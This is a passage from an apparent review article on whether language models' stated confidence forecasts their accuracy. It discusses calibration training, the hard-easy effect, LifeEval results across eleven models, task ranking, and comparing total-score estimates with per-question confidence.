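The researchers then searched for features, patterns of internal activity that can be strengthened or weakened while the model writes. They found a small group that pushed the model towards words such as "might". Suppressing 20 of these features eliminated expressions of uncertainty from answers where the model had been correctly uncertain. Suppressing the 20 main features associated with certainty did not similarly eliminate expressions of certainty from confident answers. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that the model sounds certain by default and needs extra internal activity to express uncertainty.

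Strengthening the uncertainty features corrected 32 of 34 errors in sentences, but only 1 of 241 errors in numerical ratings. The probability of writing "5" was already so high that strengthening the features made almost no difference. This is a problem for a forecast that relies on numbers, though the result comes from one small model with reasoning switched off. The rating task was also slightly unusual, because the model had to rate its confidence without first giving an answer.

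### Does calibration training remove the gap?

If training helps to cause overconfidence, different training might remove it. The usual method is to penalise a model by the squared distance between its stated confidence c and the grade of its answer, which is 1 or 0. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

The expected squared-error penalty has derivative 2(c − p) with respect to the stated confidence c, so it is smallest when c equals p, the probability that the model is right. A model that is right 60% of the time has an expected penalty of 0.24 if it states 60% and 0.36 if it states 95%. ConfTuner applies this idea to the probabilities the model assigns to every confidence level from 0 to 100, so training can adjust the whole distribution at once.

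The penalty rewards accurate confidence only on the questions used in training. If the model answers 60% of those questions correctly, it can eliminate its gap on them by writing "60%" every time, but that figure will be wrong on any task where the model's accuracy is different. The law firm therefore learns very little from a good calibration score on questions like the training data. It needs evidence from a different kind of task, preferably one where the model's accuracy is different.

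By this standard the evidence is mixed. Lin and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-3 beat a constant guess on one new kind of arithmetic but not on another. Wang and colleagues' balanced training is more encouraging because it made average confidence follow accuracy more closely from one set of questions to the next, as a forecast needs. But mathematics is very different from contracts, and a firm would need to see the method work on questions more like its own before relying on it.

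Training models to reason at length has a less consistent effect. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* reports an improvement, and in tests by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B had a smaller gap than the non-reasoning version. On the software tasks, however, Barkan and colleagues found that reasoning models, including o1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were no better than the others, and sometimes worse, both in overconfidence and in telling future successes from failures. In the five-model study, o1's advantage came from its accuracy, as did most of the gains from step-by-step prompts. Such gains improve the forecast only on tasks where reasoning makes the answers more accurate.

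### A gap that could be subtracted

Overconfidence wouldn't matter much if it were always the same size. If a model's average confidence were 20 points too high on every task, the firm could subtract 20 and have a perfect forecast. Over a collection of tasks,

mean squared error of the forecast = (average gap)² + variance of the gap

Subtracting the average gap removes the first term and leaves the second.

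Suppose one model is overconfident by 18, 20 and 22 points on three tasks, and another by 0, 20 and 40. Both are overconfident by 20 points on average. Subtracting 20 points from each forecast leaves the first model's forecasts off by at most 2 points, but leaves the second model's off by 20 points on two of the three tasks, including the one where the forecast was exact before the correction. At 79% accuracy, a forecast with a 20-point error is about as accurate as an estimate from four marked answers.

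The gap varies between models, from 22 to 59 points on the same questions in the five-model study, so a correction measured on one model can't be used for another. The gap also tends to be larger on hard tasks. If the firm took the average gap that Bhattacharyya and colleagues found on standard tasks and subtracted it from forecasts for their hard tasks, the forecasts would still be about 22 points too high.

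## Whether average confidence falls as tasks get harder

The gap between average stated confidence and accuracy usually grows as tasks get harder, and the difficulty slope determines by how much. Suppose a model's average confidence on different tasks follows a straight line:

average confidence = a + b × accuracy

Here b is the difficulty slope and a is an offset. Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives

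signed gap = a − (1 − b) × accuracy

The table shows the average confidence, with the gap in brackets, for four invented models on tasks where their accuracy is 90%, 70% and 50%.

| Offset and slope | At 90% accuracy | At 70% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 10, b = 1 | 100% (+10) | 80% (+10) | 60% (+10) |
| a = 35, b = 0.5 | 80% (−10) | 70% (0) | 60% (+10) |
| a = 60, b = 0.4 | 96% (+6) | 88% (+18) | 80% (+30) |
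| a = 80, b = 0 | 80% (−10) | 80% (+10) | 80% (+30) |

If the slope is 1 and the offset is 0, the forecast is exact on every task. If the slope is 1 and the offset is 10, the law firm can subtract 10 points from the average confidence to get the accuracy. If the slope is 0, the average confidence is the same whatever the accuracy, so it is useless as a forecast.

Slopes between 0 and 1 produce what psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Overconfidence is largest on hard tasks, shrinks as accuracy rises, and reaches zero at an accuracy of a/(1 − b). Above that point the model is underconfident. The model with a = 60 reaches that point only at 100% accuracy, so it is overconfident at every lower accuracy, and much more so on hard tasks. The firm can't tell how much to subtract unless it knows roughly how hard its questions are for the model.

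### Eleven models on six question sets

Michael and colleagues looked for this effect in 11 models from 2024 and 2025. They class five as reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4) and six as chat models (DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1). They registered their main analyses in advance and kept only questions for which every model gave a readable reply.

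Averaging their results over the 11 models gives:

| Question set | Questions | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science exams) | 995 | 96.2% | 91.0% | −5 points |
| SAT-EN (reading passages from a college admission test) | 173 | 94.4% | 82.0% | −12 points |
| BoolQ (true or false) | 2,503 | 82.0% | 92.4% | +10 points |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles from a law school admission test) | 86 | 58.6% | 84.0% | +25 points |
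| LifeEval (age at death) | 751 | 53.4% | 60.6% | +7 points |
| HaluEval (judging a supplied answer) | 1,790 | 52.1% | 68.9% | +17 points |

The paper's headline figures are 88% average confidence and 79% accuracy. Weighting the rows above by their number of questions gives 81% and 72%. The pooling method changes both figures, but average confidence exceeds accuracy by 9 points either way.

That average includes both overconfidence and underconfidence. On SciQ and SAT-EN, every model except Llama 3.1 8B was underconfident. For example, o3 got 97.7% of the SAT-EN questions right with an average confidence of 75.6%. A firm that had learned to subtract 9 points from every forecast would have made the underconfident ones worse.

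Some of the underconfidence may come from the prompt. The SciQ and SAT-EN prompts required a probability for every option, while the BoolQ prompt required a single confidence, and naming alternatives tends to lower confidence in the chosen answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because the LSAT-AR prompt also required a probability for every option, yet LSAT-AR had the largest overconfidence in the table.

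In HaluEval, the model rates an answer that the prompt presents as the model's own, rather than answering a question itself. About half of these answers are deliberately false, so "accuracy" is 52.1% for every model. o3's average confidence was close to that, at 53.8%, but Claude Sonnet 4's was 95.7%.

### How LifeEval sets difficulty

SciQ and LSAT-AR differ in subject and style as well as difficulty, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of difficulty. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the rest of the question the same. In each question, the model guesses a person's age at death from their sex and an age they have reached, and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

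The US Social Security Administration publishes life tables, which give the probability qᵢ that a man or woman who reaches age i will die at that age. To die at age i, someone who has reached age a must first survive every year from a to i − 1. The probability of this is

Sᵢ = (1 − qₐ) × (1 − qₐ₊₁) × ... × (1 − qᵢ₋₁)

and the probability of dying at age i is Sᵢ × qᵢ. Adding these products over all the ages within the allowed distance of the guess gives the true probability that the guess is right.

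Take a man who has reached 98, with invented death rates of 30% at 98, 35% at 99 and 40% at 100. A model guesses that he will die at 99, give or take one year. The true probability is

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.35 + 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.40 = 0.727

so a calibrated model would state about 73%.

Michael and colleagues define a question's difficulty as 1 minus the score that the best possible guess would get. That best score averages 56.8%, and the models averaged 53.4%, so their guesses were nearly as good as they could be. The models made similar guesses but differed in how confident they were in them.

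The models' average confidence was 80.5% when the guess had to be within 20 years and 34.2% when it had to be within one year. The true probabilities were 92.0% and 9.6%, so the models were 11.5 points underconfident on the easiest questions and about 25 points overconfident on the hardest.

### Inverting the slope

These two results are enough to estimate a difficulty slope:

b = (80.5 − 34.2) / (92.0 − 9.6) = 46.3 / 82.4 ≈ 0.56

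The offset is then 34.2 − 0.56 × 9.6, or about 28.8 points. The line crosses from overconfidence to underconfidence at an accuracy of about 66%.

If the firm knew this line, it could turn it around and calculate accuracy from average confidence:

accuracy = (average confidence − 28.8) / 0.56

Dividing by 0.56 multiplies any error in the average by about 1.8. If a change in the prompt's wording raised the average by 5 points, the forecast would rise by about 9.

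LifeEval illustrates this. The average confidence over all its questions was 60.6%, which converts to a forecast accuracy of about 57%. The actual accuracy was 53.4%. Although the average confidence was less than 2 points above the line, the forecast was more than 3 points too high. It was still a good forecast, and better than using the original 60.6%.

The same line fails on other question sets. It converts LSAT-AR's average confidence of 84.0% to an accuracy of 98%, but the models got 58.6% right. It converts SciQ's 91.0% to 111%, which is impossible. A correction learned from one kind of task only works on new tasks if their confidence and accuracy follow the same line.

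### Reasoning models and chat models

The average slope hides large differences among the 11 models. In the table below, each model's slope is 1 minus the coefficient that Michael and colleagues report for overconfidence against difficulty. This is approximate because it assumes that accuracy falls by one point for each point of difficulty, but the models were close enough to the ceiling for the error to be small. The last column gives the share of replies with strong evidence that the model was using specific figures from the life tables.

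| Model | Class | Average confidence | Difficulty slope | Replies using life-table figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 57.2% | 0.95 | 71.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.4% | 0.91 | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 53.1% | 0.82 | 0.1% |
| o3 | Reasoning | 54.1% | 0.81 | 50.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 63.6% | 0.81 | 34.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 49.8% | 0.67 | 0.3% |
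| GPT-4o | Chat | 59.8% | 0.40 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 63.7% | 0.22 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 72.0% | 0.13 | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 59.9% | 0.06 | 9.9% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 79.8% | 0.00 | 0% |

The average slope is 0.83 for the reasoning models and 0.27 for the chat models. Forecasting accuracy from average confidence requires dividing by this slope, which multiplies errors by a harmless 1.2 for the reasoning models but by 3.7 for the chat models, and by about 8 for Llama 3.1 70B. Claude Haiku 3's average confidence was about 80% however wide the allowed range was, so it can't be used to forecast accuracy this way.

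The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability was also higher for the reasoning models, averaging 0.94 compared with 0.48 for the chat models. Correlation measures how closely the two move together, regardless of the size of the movements, so a model could have a high correlation and a low slope. The reasoning models had both a high correlation and a high slope.

Memory of the life tables doesn't explain the reasoning models' whole advantage. A model that knows the death rates can calculate the right confidence, which it couldn't do for a question about a contract. Michael and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to check every reply for signs of such recall, and found them in at least half of the replies from three of the five reasoning models. Excluding those replies lowers o3's slope from 0.81 to 0.59, though only 36 of its replies remain. But the two Claude Sonnet models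 hardly ever used specific figures, and their slopes on the remaining replies were 0.82 and 0.74, compared with 0.40 for GPT-4o. The reasoning models also differ from most of the chat models in age and general ability, so reasoning itself may not explain the whole advantage either.

### Whether noise alone produces the effect

Researchers knew about the hard-easy effect in people long before language models existed, and a common explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. Michael and colleagues favour this explanation and cite a 1994 paper by the psychologists Erev, Wallsten and Budescu on how random error contributes to simultaneous overconfidence and underconfidence.

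Random error doesn't always lower the slope. Suppose a model states its true chance of success plus an error that is as often positive as negative. Over 400 questions the errors mostly cancel, and the slope is 1. They don't cancel near 0% and 100%, where errors can be large in only one direction. The slope falls below 1 if the model can estimate a question's difficulty only roughly and so states a confidence closer to its usual success rate.

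Suppose half of all questions are easy for a model, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. The model correctly judges which kind it faces three times out of four. Its success rate is then 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80% on questions it judges easy, and 60% on those it judges hard. If the model is calibrated, it therefore states 80% or 60% confidence.

On a task with only easy questions, this model's stated confidence is 80% on three-quarters of them and 60% on the rest. Its average confidence is therefore 75%, but its accuracy is 90%. On a task with only hard questions, its average confidence is 65% and its accuracy is 50%. The difficulty slope is (75 − 65) / (90 − 50) = 0.25. Although the model is perfectly calibrated over the whole mix, its forecast is 15 points too low on the easy task and 15 points too high on the hard one.

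This version of the explanation makes a prediction that one can test. Let c be the stated confidence and p the true probability of success. If c is calibrated, the covariance of c and p equals the variance of c, so

difficulty slope = Cov(c, p) / Var(p) = Var(c) / Var(p) = r²

where r is the correlation between c and p. In the example, r is 0.5 and the slope is 0.25. On LifeEval, the reasoning models' correlation of 0.94 predicts a slope of 0.88, and the actual slope was 0.83. The chat models' 0.48 predicts 0.23, and the actual slope was 0.27. The comparison is rough, because these are averages over quite different models, but noise and hedging could account for slopes of about this size.

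Noise can't account for the chat models' general level of confidence. A calibrated model that hedges has the right average confidence over the whole test, because its errors on easy and hard questions cancel. The reasoning models come close to this, with an average confidence of 53.5% and a score of 54.2%. The chat models' average confidence was 66.5% and their score was 52.8%, so they were also biased upwards by about 14 points. They may have been hedging towards their success rate on easier tests, but that would mean their idea of a typical question was wrong, which is more than noise. Michael and colleagues also think that noise isn't the full explanation, since a model can't allow for relevant facts that it doesn't know it lacks.

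Which remedy might help depends on the explanation. Training a hedging model to be less confident would reduce forecast error on hard tasks and increase it on easy ones. Raising the slope requires giving the model better information about which questions are hard for it.

### Difficulty that the question doesn't show

The wording of a LifeEval question indicates how hard it is. A model can tell that "within 1 year" is harder than "within 20 years" without knowing anything about its own abilities. A question about a contract has no such label, and a clause that the model misreads may look no different from one it reads correctly.

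The other question sets in the same study suggest that the LifeEval slope doesn't carry over to this kind of difficulty. Seven of the models did at least 50 points worse on LSAT-AR than on SAT-EN. The prompts for the two sets were nearly identical, so the comparison is fairly clean. (The other four models got at least 95% of the LSAT-AR questions right, so it wasn't a hard test for them.)

| Model | Accuracy, SAT-EN | Accuracy, LSAT-AR | Confidence, SAT-EN | Confidence, LSAT-AR | Slope between them | LifeEval slope |
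|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 98% | 42% | 84% | 81% | 0.06 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99% | 45% | 83% | 71% | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 36% | 79% | 86% | −0.11 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 35% | 73% | 64% | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 38% | 86% | 90% | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 34% | 86% | 89% | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 88% | 29% | 68% | 67% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

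The contrast is most striking for Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose confidence on LifeEval fell by about 0.8 points for each point its accuracy fell. On the logic puzzles, its accuracy was 56 points lower but its confidence was only 3 points lower. GPT-4o and the two Llama models were more confident on the test they mostly failed. Averaged over the seven models, confidence fell by 0.03 points per point of accuracy between these tests, compared with 0.33 on LifeEval.

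LSAT-AR has only 86 questions, so each model's accuracy on it has a standard error of about 5 points, but that is far too small to explain differences of 50 points or more. The puzzles and the reading passages also differ in ways other than difficulty, but so do most pairs of tasks a firm might want to compare.

*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tests hidden difficulty more directly. It gave 38 models 60 graduate-level economics problems, each with and without an added passage that looked relevant but had no bearing on the answer. The passages had a median length of 37 words and lowered the share of correct answers by 12.3 percentage points.

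In a separate request, the models rated the difficulty of each version from 1 to 10 without solving it. They rated the versions with the added passage 0.18 points easier on average. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but the models didn't rate these versions as harder. A forecast based on the ratings would have stayed the same or risen slightly while accuracy fell by 12 points.

The ratings correlated only weakly with accuracy (−0.19). When Akimitsu sorted the original problems into four groups by rating, from easiest to hardest, accuracy was 67%, 68%, 59% and 38%. The models could pick out the hardest problems, but their ratings were little help in predicting accuracy on the rest. The added passage lowered accuracy most, by almost 18 points, on the problems the models rated easiest.

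The models rated difficulty rather than stating their confidence, and they did so before attempting the problems. A model might notice the trouble while working on an answer. Still, the result is relevant to the law firm, because most clauses in a contract have nothing to do with the question.

A model does answer harder problems differently. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured the difficulty of 1,000 competition mathematics problems by the share of other models that failed them. They then gave a model seven rewritten versions of each problem, including a Chinese translation and a dialogue. The model's answers to the seven versions tended to disagree more on problems that more of the other models failed, with a rank correlation of about 0.54. Its solutions to those problems also tended to be longer, with a correlation of about 0.53.

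When Bao and colleagues looked only at problems the model had answered correctly, the correlations were still 0.49 for disagreement and 0.54 for length, so the model's errors could explain only part of them. A model's behaviour therefore contains some information about difficulty even when its answer is right. A model could in principle use this information when stating its confidence, but the LSAT-AR results suggest that the models made little use of it there.

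### Order between unlike tasks

A user who doesn't trust the level of the average might still use it to rank tasks. The firm could ask whether a model is better at leases or at employment contracts, for instance. Good discrimination within each task doesn't guarantee that the ranking will be right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions of each kind:

| | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Average confidence |
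|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leases | 80% | 70% | 50% | 66% |
| Employment contracts | 60% | 95% | 75% | 87% |

Within each task, every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. But average confidence ranks the tasks in the wrong order by a wide margin. If the firm pooled the 200 questions, the AUROC would drop to 0.62, because the wrong answers about employment contracts have higher confidence than the right answers about leases.

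This happens when something that differs between tasks, such as the language, subject or format, raises or lowers all the confidences on a task together. Within a task, this shift affects right and wrong answers equally, so AUROC doesn't detect it. Papers that report a separate AUROC for each dataset therefore can't show whether a model's average confidence would rank the datasets correctly by accuracy.

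Grossman and Chen found a case where a model's average confidence was higher on the harder task, possibly because of the language of the text. They had models rate how hard texts are to read and state, from 1 to 9, how confident they were that the rating would agree with human raters. In the Vikidia datasets, each of 150 pairs contains an encyclopedia article for adults and a version rewritten for children, and a model is right if it rates the children's version as easier. Llama 3.1 70B was right on 88.7% of the English pairs and 94.7% of the French ones, but its average confidence was 8.03 in English and 7.57 in French.

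This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The difference in accuracy is 133 correctly ordered pairs against 142, a little under two standard errors. Also, the confidence applies to the rating of a single text, while accuracy is measured on pairs of texts. A model could be unsure of its exact ratings in French and still put nearly every pair in the right order.

The same study shows that confidence can predict accuracy better within a dataset. In 11 other datasets, each text had a correct value based on human ratings or school grade levels. Grossman and Chen compared the quarter of texts with the highest confidence to the quarter with the lowest. In 10 of the 11 datasets, the model's ratings agreed more closely with the correct values in the high-confidence group, by an average of 17 points of correlation.

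Without using labels, Ren and colleagues tried several ways to rank their tasks of predicting one column of a table from the others. Some of their predictors needed only a description of the task. They asked the model to predict its own score, to rate its confidence in the task from 1 to 5, or to rate it from 0 to 1. Other predictors used the model's output on each row:

| Predictor | What it measures |
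|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | Mean of the confidences the model writes |
| Average maximum class probability | How close the token-based predictions are to 0 or 1 |
| Standard deviation of stated confidence | Whether the model's confidence varies between rows |
| Standard deviation of the predictions | Whether the predictions themselves vary between rows |

They included the standard deviations because models sometimes fail by giving almost the same reply for every row, which an average can't reveal. They also tried masking, which hides known columns and measures how well the model predicts them. Masking requires no labels for the column of interest, but the other columns must be filled in.

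Ratings of a whole task from its description were comparatively unreliable, while the distribution of a model's predictions over the rows gave a strong signal. This partly supports looking at answers to individual questions, although the signal came from the predictions and not only from stated confidence. The models varied widely in how well they could anticipate their own performance, and those that were better at the prediction tasks also anticipated their performance better.

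These results concern ranking tasks by AUROC, which can be very different from accuracy. If 95% of the people in a table have a low income, a model that predicts "low" for everyone is right 95% of the time, but its AUROC is 0.5. A good predictor of AUROC might therefore rank tasks in the wrong order by accuracy.

Ren and colleagues also found direct evidence that the level of a model's predictions shifts from task to task. On many tasks, its probabilities were consistently too high or too low, even when it ranked the rows well. GPT-4o-mini had a median AUROC of 0.72 over the main tasks but a median calibration error of 24 points. These were token probabilities for an outcome such as a high income, so a shift in them isn't the same as overconfidence. But as in the lease example, the order of the predictions was useful within a task, while their level was unreliable between tasks.

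A small experiment in Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, compares the ranking of tasks with discrimination within them. The paper is mainly about how to keep a model from losing old abilities when it learns new ones. As a side test, the researchers compared average confidence with accuracy for three small Qwen models on seven sets of multiple-choice questions:

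| Model | Rank correlation over seven tasks | AUROC for single answers | Gap between average confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.68 | 0.68 | 33 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.86 | 0.79 | 6 points |

Qwen3 4B separated right answers from wrong ones better than the 1.7B model and was better calibrated, but it ranked the tasks slightly worse. With only seven tasks, the difference in ranking is weak evidence, because swapping two adjacent tasks in one ranking could account for all of it. Neither model's correlation is significantly different from zero at the 5% level. Qwen3.5 4B's correlation is significant, and that model also did best on the other measures.

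Cho and colleagues calculated token-probability confidence from the likelihood that a model assigned to each answer option, and did not use confidence that the models stated in writing. Their results therefore can't show that stated confidence would rank tasks equally well. There is reason to doubt that it would, because three of the models that Michael and colleagues tested stated more confidence on logic puzzles that they mostly failed than on reading questions that they mostly got right.

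## Asking for a total score instead of averaging question by question

A user can ask the model "How many of these ten questions did you answer correctly?" instead of asking for its confidence in each answer. Dividing the reply, called a frequency estimate, by ten gives another forecast of accuracy. This forecast should match the model's average stated confidence, but it often doesn't.

### The total should equal the sum of the confidences

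Let pᵢ be the probability that answer i is right, and let N be the number of right answers out of n. The expected value of N is

E[N] = p₁ + p₂ + ... + pₙ

In the ten-question table near the beginning, the model gave four answers 90% confidence, four 80% and two 60%. The sum is 3.6 + 3.2 + 1.2 = 8.0, so a model with these confidences should predict 8 right answers.

This is true even if the errors are correlated. Suppose there is a 60% chance that all ten answers are right, a 20% chance that only the eight most confident ones are, a 10% chance that only the four 90% answers are, and a 10% chance that none are. Each answer still has its stated probability of being right, and the expected total is 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.0. The correlation only makes the total less predictable, raising its standard deviation to 3.2 answers from the 1.2 it would be if the answers were independent.

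The example also shows how a model could give a different total without contradicting itself. The most likely total is 10, so a model that takes "how many" to mean "what is the most likely number" could reply 10. A prompt should therefore ask for the number the model expects on average. Rounding can also cause small differences, since a model whose confidences add up to 7.6 has to write 8 if the prompt requires a whole number.

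A larger difference means that at least one forecast is wrong. If the model replies "6", its two forecasts are 80% and 60%. They are 20 points apart, so at least one is off by 10 points or more, whatever the accuracy is. The law firm can make this check without an answer key. Agreement between the forecasts is less informative, because both could be wrong by the same amount.

### The same disagreement in people

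People's estimates of their total score also disagree with their confidence in single answers. In *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) gave 80 German students 350 two-option questions. Fifty were general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. The other 300 covered every pair from a random sample of 25 large West German cities, and the students chose which city had more inhabitants. They stated a confidence from 50% to 100% in each answer, and after every 50 questions they estimated how many they had got right.

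The students answered 52.9% of the general-knowledge questions correctly, with an average confidence of 66.7%. An average that high corresponds to about 33 right answers out of 50. The students' own estimate of their total was about 25, much closer to the actual figure of about 26.

On the city questions, the estimated totals were about 9 answers in 50 too low, or 18 percentage points. The theory predicted no overconfidence in single answers on these questions, and Gigerenzer and colleagues report that their experiments confirmed this prediction. The estimated total was therefore a worse forecast than the average confidence for randomly chosen questions.

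Their explanation is that the two requests make people think of different reference classes, the sets of past cases they use to judge the present one. Someone who doesn't know which of two cities is bigger might notice that only one has a team in the top football league. Among large West German cities, the one with the team was bigger in 91% of such pairs. A person who has learned this from experience will state about 91% confidence and, if the pairs are chosen at random, will be right about that often.

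Quiz writers like questions where the usual clues mislead. For example, almost everyone gets it wrong when asked whether New York or Rome is farther north. Confidence based on ordinary experience is too high for such questions. People estimate their total score from experience of past quizzes instead, so they allow for trick questions even when a quiz has none.

If language models behaved the same way, asking for a total would predict accuracy better on tests like Humanity's Last Exam, whose organisers kept questions that models got wrong. Averaging confidence would predict it better on the law firm's questions, which nobody chose for being misleading. It is unclear whether the theory applies to models, because it assumes that people learn these frequencies accurately from experience.

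Critics have disputed both the theory and what counts as an error. *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (Gigerenzer, 1991) argues that most so-called errors of this kind don't violate probability theory, because the probability of a single event is a different thing from a relative frequency. On a strict version of this view, a single answer has no probability of being right, so there are no probabilities to add up. That may be a fair defence of the students, but it doesn't help the firm, which wants to use the average to estimate a frequency.

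In a 1996 exchange quoted in Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky accepted that the two judgments differ. They credited May with first reporting this in 1987 and noted that estimated totals are generally low, but they objected that judgments of frequency can have large biases of their own. The city questions support this objection, since the 18-point underestimate there is larger than the 14-point overconfidence that disappeared when the students estimated totals on the other set.

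### Overestimation and overprecision

A theory published in 2008 explains errors in totals without different reference classes. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, point out that researchers use "overconfidence" for several different things. Overestimation means thinking that one did better than one did. Overprecision means being too sure that one's belief is accurate. (They also discuss overplacement, an exaggerated belief that one is better than other people.)

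Confidence in a single answer doesn't distinguish overestimation from overprecision. Someone who states 90% confidence on questions they get right 70% of the time both overestimates their success and is too sure of what they know. Asking for a total makes it possible to distinguish the two errors. If a model predicts with certainty that it got exactly 7 out of 10 right, but its scores on such sets average 7 and range from 4 to 10, it doesn't overestimate its score but is far too sure of it. Overestimation matters most for a forecast of accuracy, but the firm could also ask for a range along with the total to get an idea of how far off the forecast might be.

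Moore and Healy assume that a person starts with an expected score m and gets a noisy impression y of their actual score from taking the quiz. The best estimate is a weighted average:

estimated score = w × m + (1 − w) × y

Here w is between 0 and 1 and is larger when the impression is noisier. If m is 5 out of 10 and w is 0.4, a person who scores 9 will estimate 7.4 on average, and a person who scores 2 will estimate 3.2. People therefore underestimate themselves on easy quizzes and overestimate themselves on hard ones, even though they use their information as well as possible. The difficulty slope in this example is 0.6.

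Asking for a total score doesn't avoid the hard-easy effect. If a model can't estimate how hard a set of questions is for it, it can't accurately estimate its total score either.

### Leaving out the answers

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* compared three ways of asking on Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, all released in 2024. The questions covered physics, chemistry and biology at three levels. The high-school and college questions came from MMLU, and the expert questions from GPQA, a multiple-choice test written by people who had a PhD or were working towards one.

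One prompt asked the model for an answer and its confidence in that answer. Another, modelled on a quiz, asked the model to answer ten questions and then estimate how many it had got right. The researchers' own answer-free method showed the model ten questions and asked it to say, without explanation, how many it could answer correctly, from 0 to 10. The model answered the questions in a separate request.

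These are the average ECEs over the nine combinations of subject and level, in percentage points:

| Model | Confidence per question | Total after answering | Total without answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 27.0 | 24.7 | 14.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 38.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |

The averages here come from the paper's nine separate results for each method. Its printed column of averages swaps the figures for Claude 3 and GPT-4o. The text repeats the mistake where it states that the answer-free method reduced GPT-4o's ECE by 58.4% compared with the plain prompt. That was Claude 3's reduction, and GPT-4o's was 43%.

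Asking for a total after answering made little difference on average. It helped GPT-4o by about 5 points, hurt Claude 3 by about as much, and helped Llama slightly. Leaving out the answers had a much larger effect, cutting the three models' average ECE from 27.1 to 13.8 points. For GPT-4o alone, the two changes helped about equally.

### Whether the ECEs are comparable

Switching from single answers to sets of ten can lower ECE without improving the forecast. Each set contributes one average confidence and one accuracy, so errors within a set can cancel before ECE is calculated. The invented model whose errors cancelled was right on 80% of the answers it gave 90% confidence and 70% of those it gave 60%, so its ECE for single answers is 10 points. If every set of ten contained five answers of each kind, the average confidence would be 75% in every set and accuracy would also average 75% across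 sets, so the ECE for sets would be close to zero.

The signed gap doesn't have this problem, because it is the same whether one averages over answers or over equal-sized sets. The paper's appendix gives average confidence for four more models. These are their signed gaps on the expert physics questions, in points:

| Model | Confidence per question | Total after answering | Total without answering |
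|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +65 | +56 | +37 |
| Llama 3 8B | +50 | +47 | +19 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | +43 | +38 | +32 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | +55 | +54 | +35 |
| Mean | +53 | +49 | +31 |

Asking for a total reduced overconfidence by 4 points on average, and leaving out the answers reduced it by another 18. The forecasts were still 31 points too high.

### Easy questions, set size and rounding

GPT-4o's estimates of its total score also followed difficulty more closely when it made them without answering the questions. A line fitted to its results for the nine combinations has a difficulty slope of 0.78 without answering and 0.51 after answering. Answering first mainly raised its estimates on the hard questions. On expert chemistry, it got about 38% right but estimated 69% after answering and 51% without answering. On high-school biology, it got about 95% right, and both estimates were over 99%.

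The other two models' estimates were less sensitive to difficulty, so lowering them caused underconfidence on easy questions. On college biology, Llama 3 70B got 90% right, and its ECE rose from 1.4 points with the plain prompt to 17.1 with the answer-free one. Claude 3 got 89% right, and its ECE rose from 4.2 to 17.1. Errors this large can't all be overconfidence, because average confidence would then exceed 100%. The firm can't assume the answer-free total is the better forecast unless it has reason to think its questions are hard for the model.

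Another limitation is that a total from 0 to 10 has only eleven possible values, so rounding can move the forecast for one set by up to 5 percentage points. These errors mostly cancel in the average, as they do with single confidences, but if a model's estimate is 9.6 right answers for every set, it will write 10 each time and the forecast will be 4 percentage points too high.

When the researchers gave GPT-4o five questions at a time instead of ten, its performance didn't change substantially, but its average signed gap rose from 17.3 to 23.0 points for totals after answering and from 11.6 to 16.1 for totals without answering. Rounding may explain part of the increase. On high-school chemistry, its estimate after answering rose from 92.5% to 99.5%, though its accuracy stayed at 80.5%. Shuffling the questions made almost no difference to the average gap.

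GPT-4o also answered 100 questions from each of two sets without answer options. On NaturalQuestions, where it got 74% right, all three prompts gave forecasts between 75% and 78%. On SimpleQA, a harder set of short factual questions, it got 31% to 36% right. Its average confidence per question was 87%, which was 56 points too high, and its total after answering was 78%, which was 42 points too high. Its answer-free total was much closer at 25%, which was 11 points too low. The paper reports an ECE of 6 points for the answer-free total, but that can't be right if the other figures are right, because ECE can't be smaller than the 11-point gap between the forecast and the accuracy.

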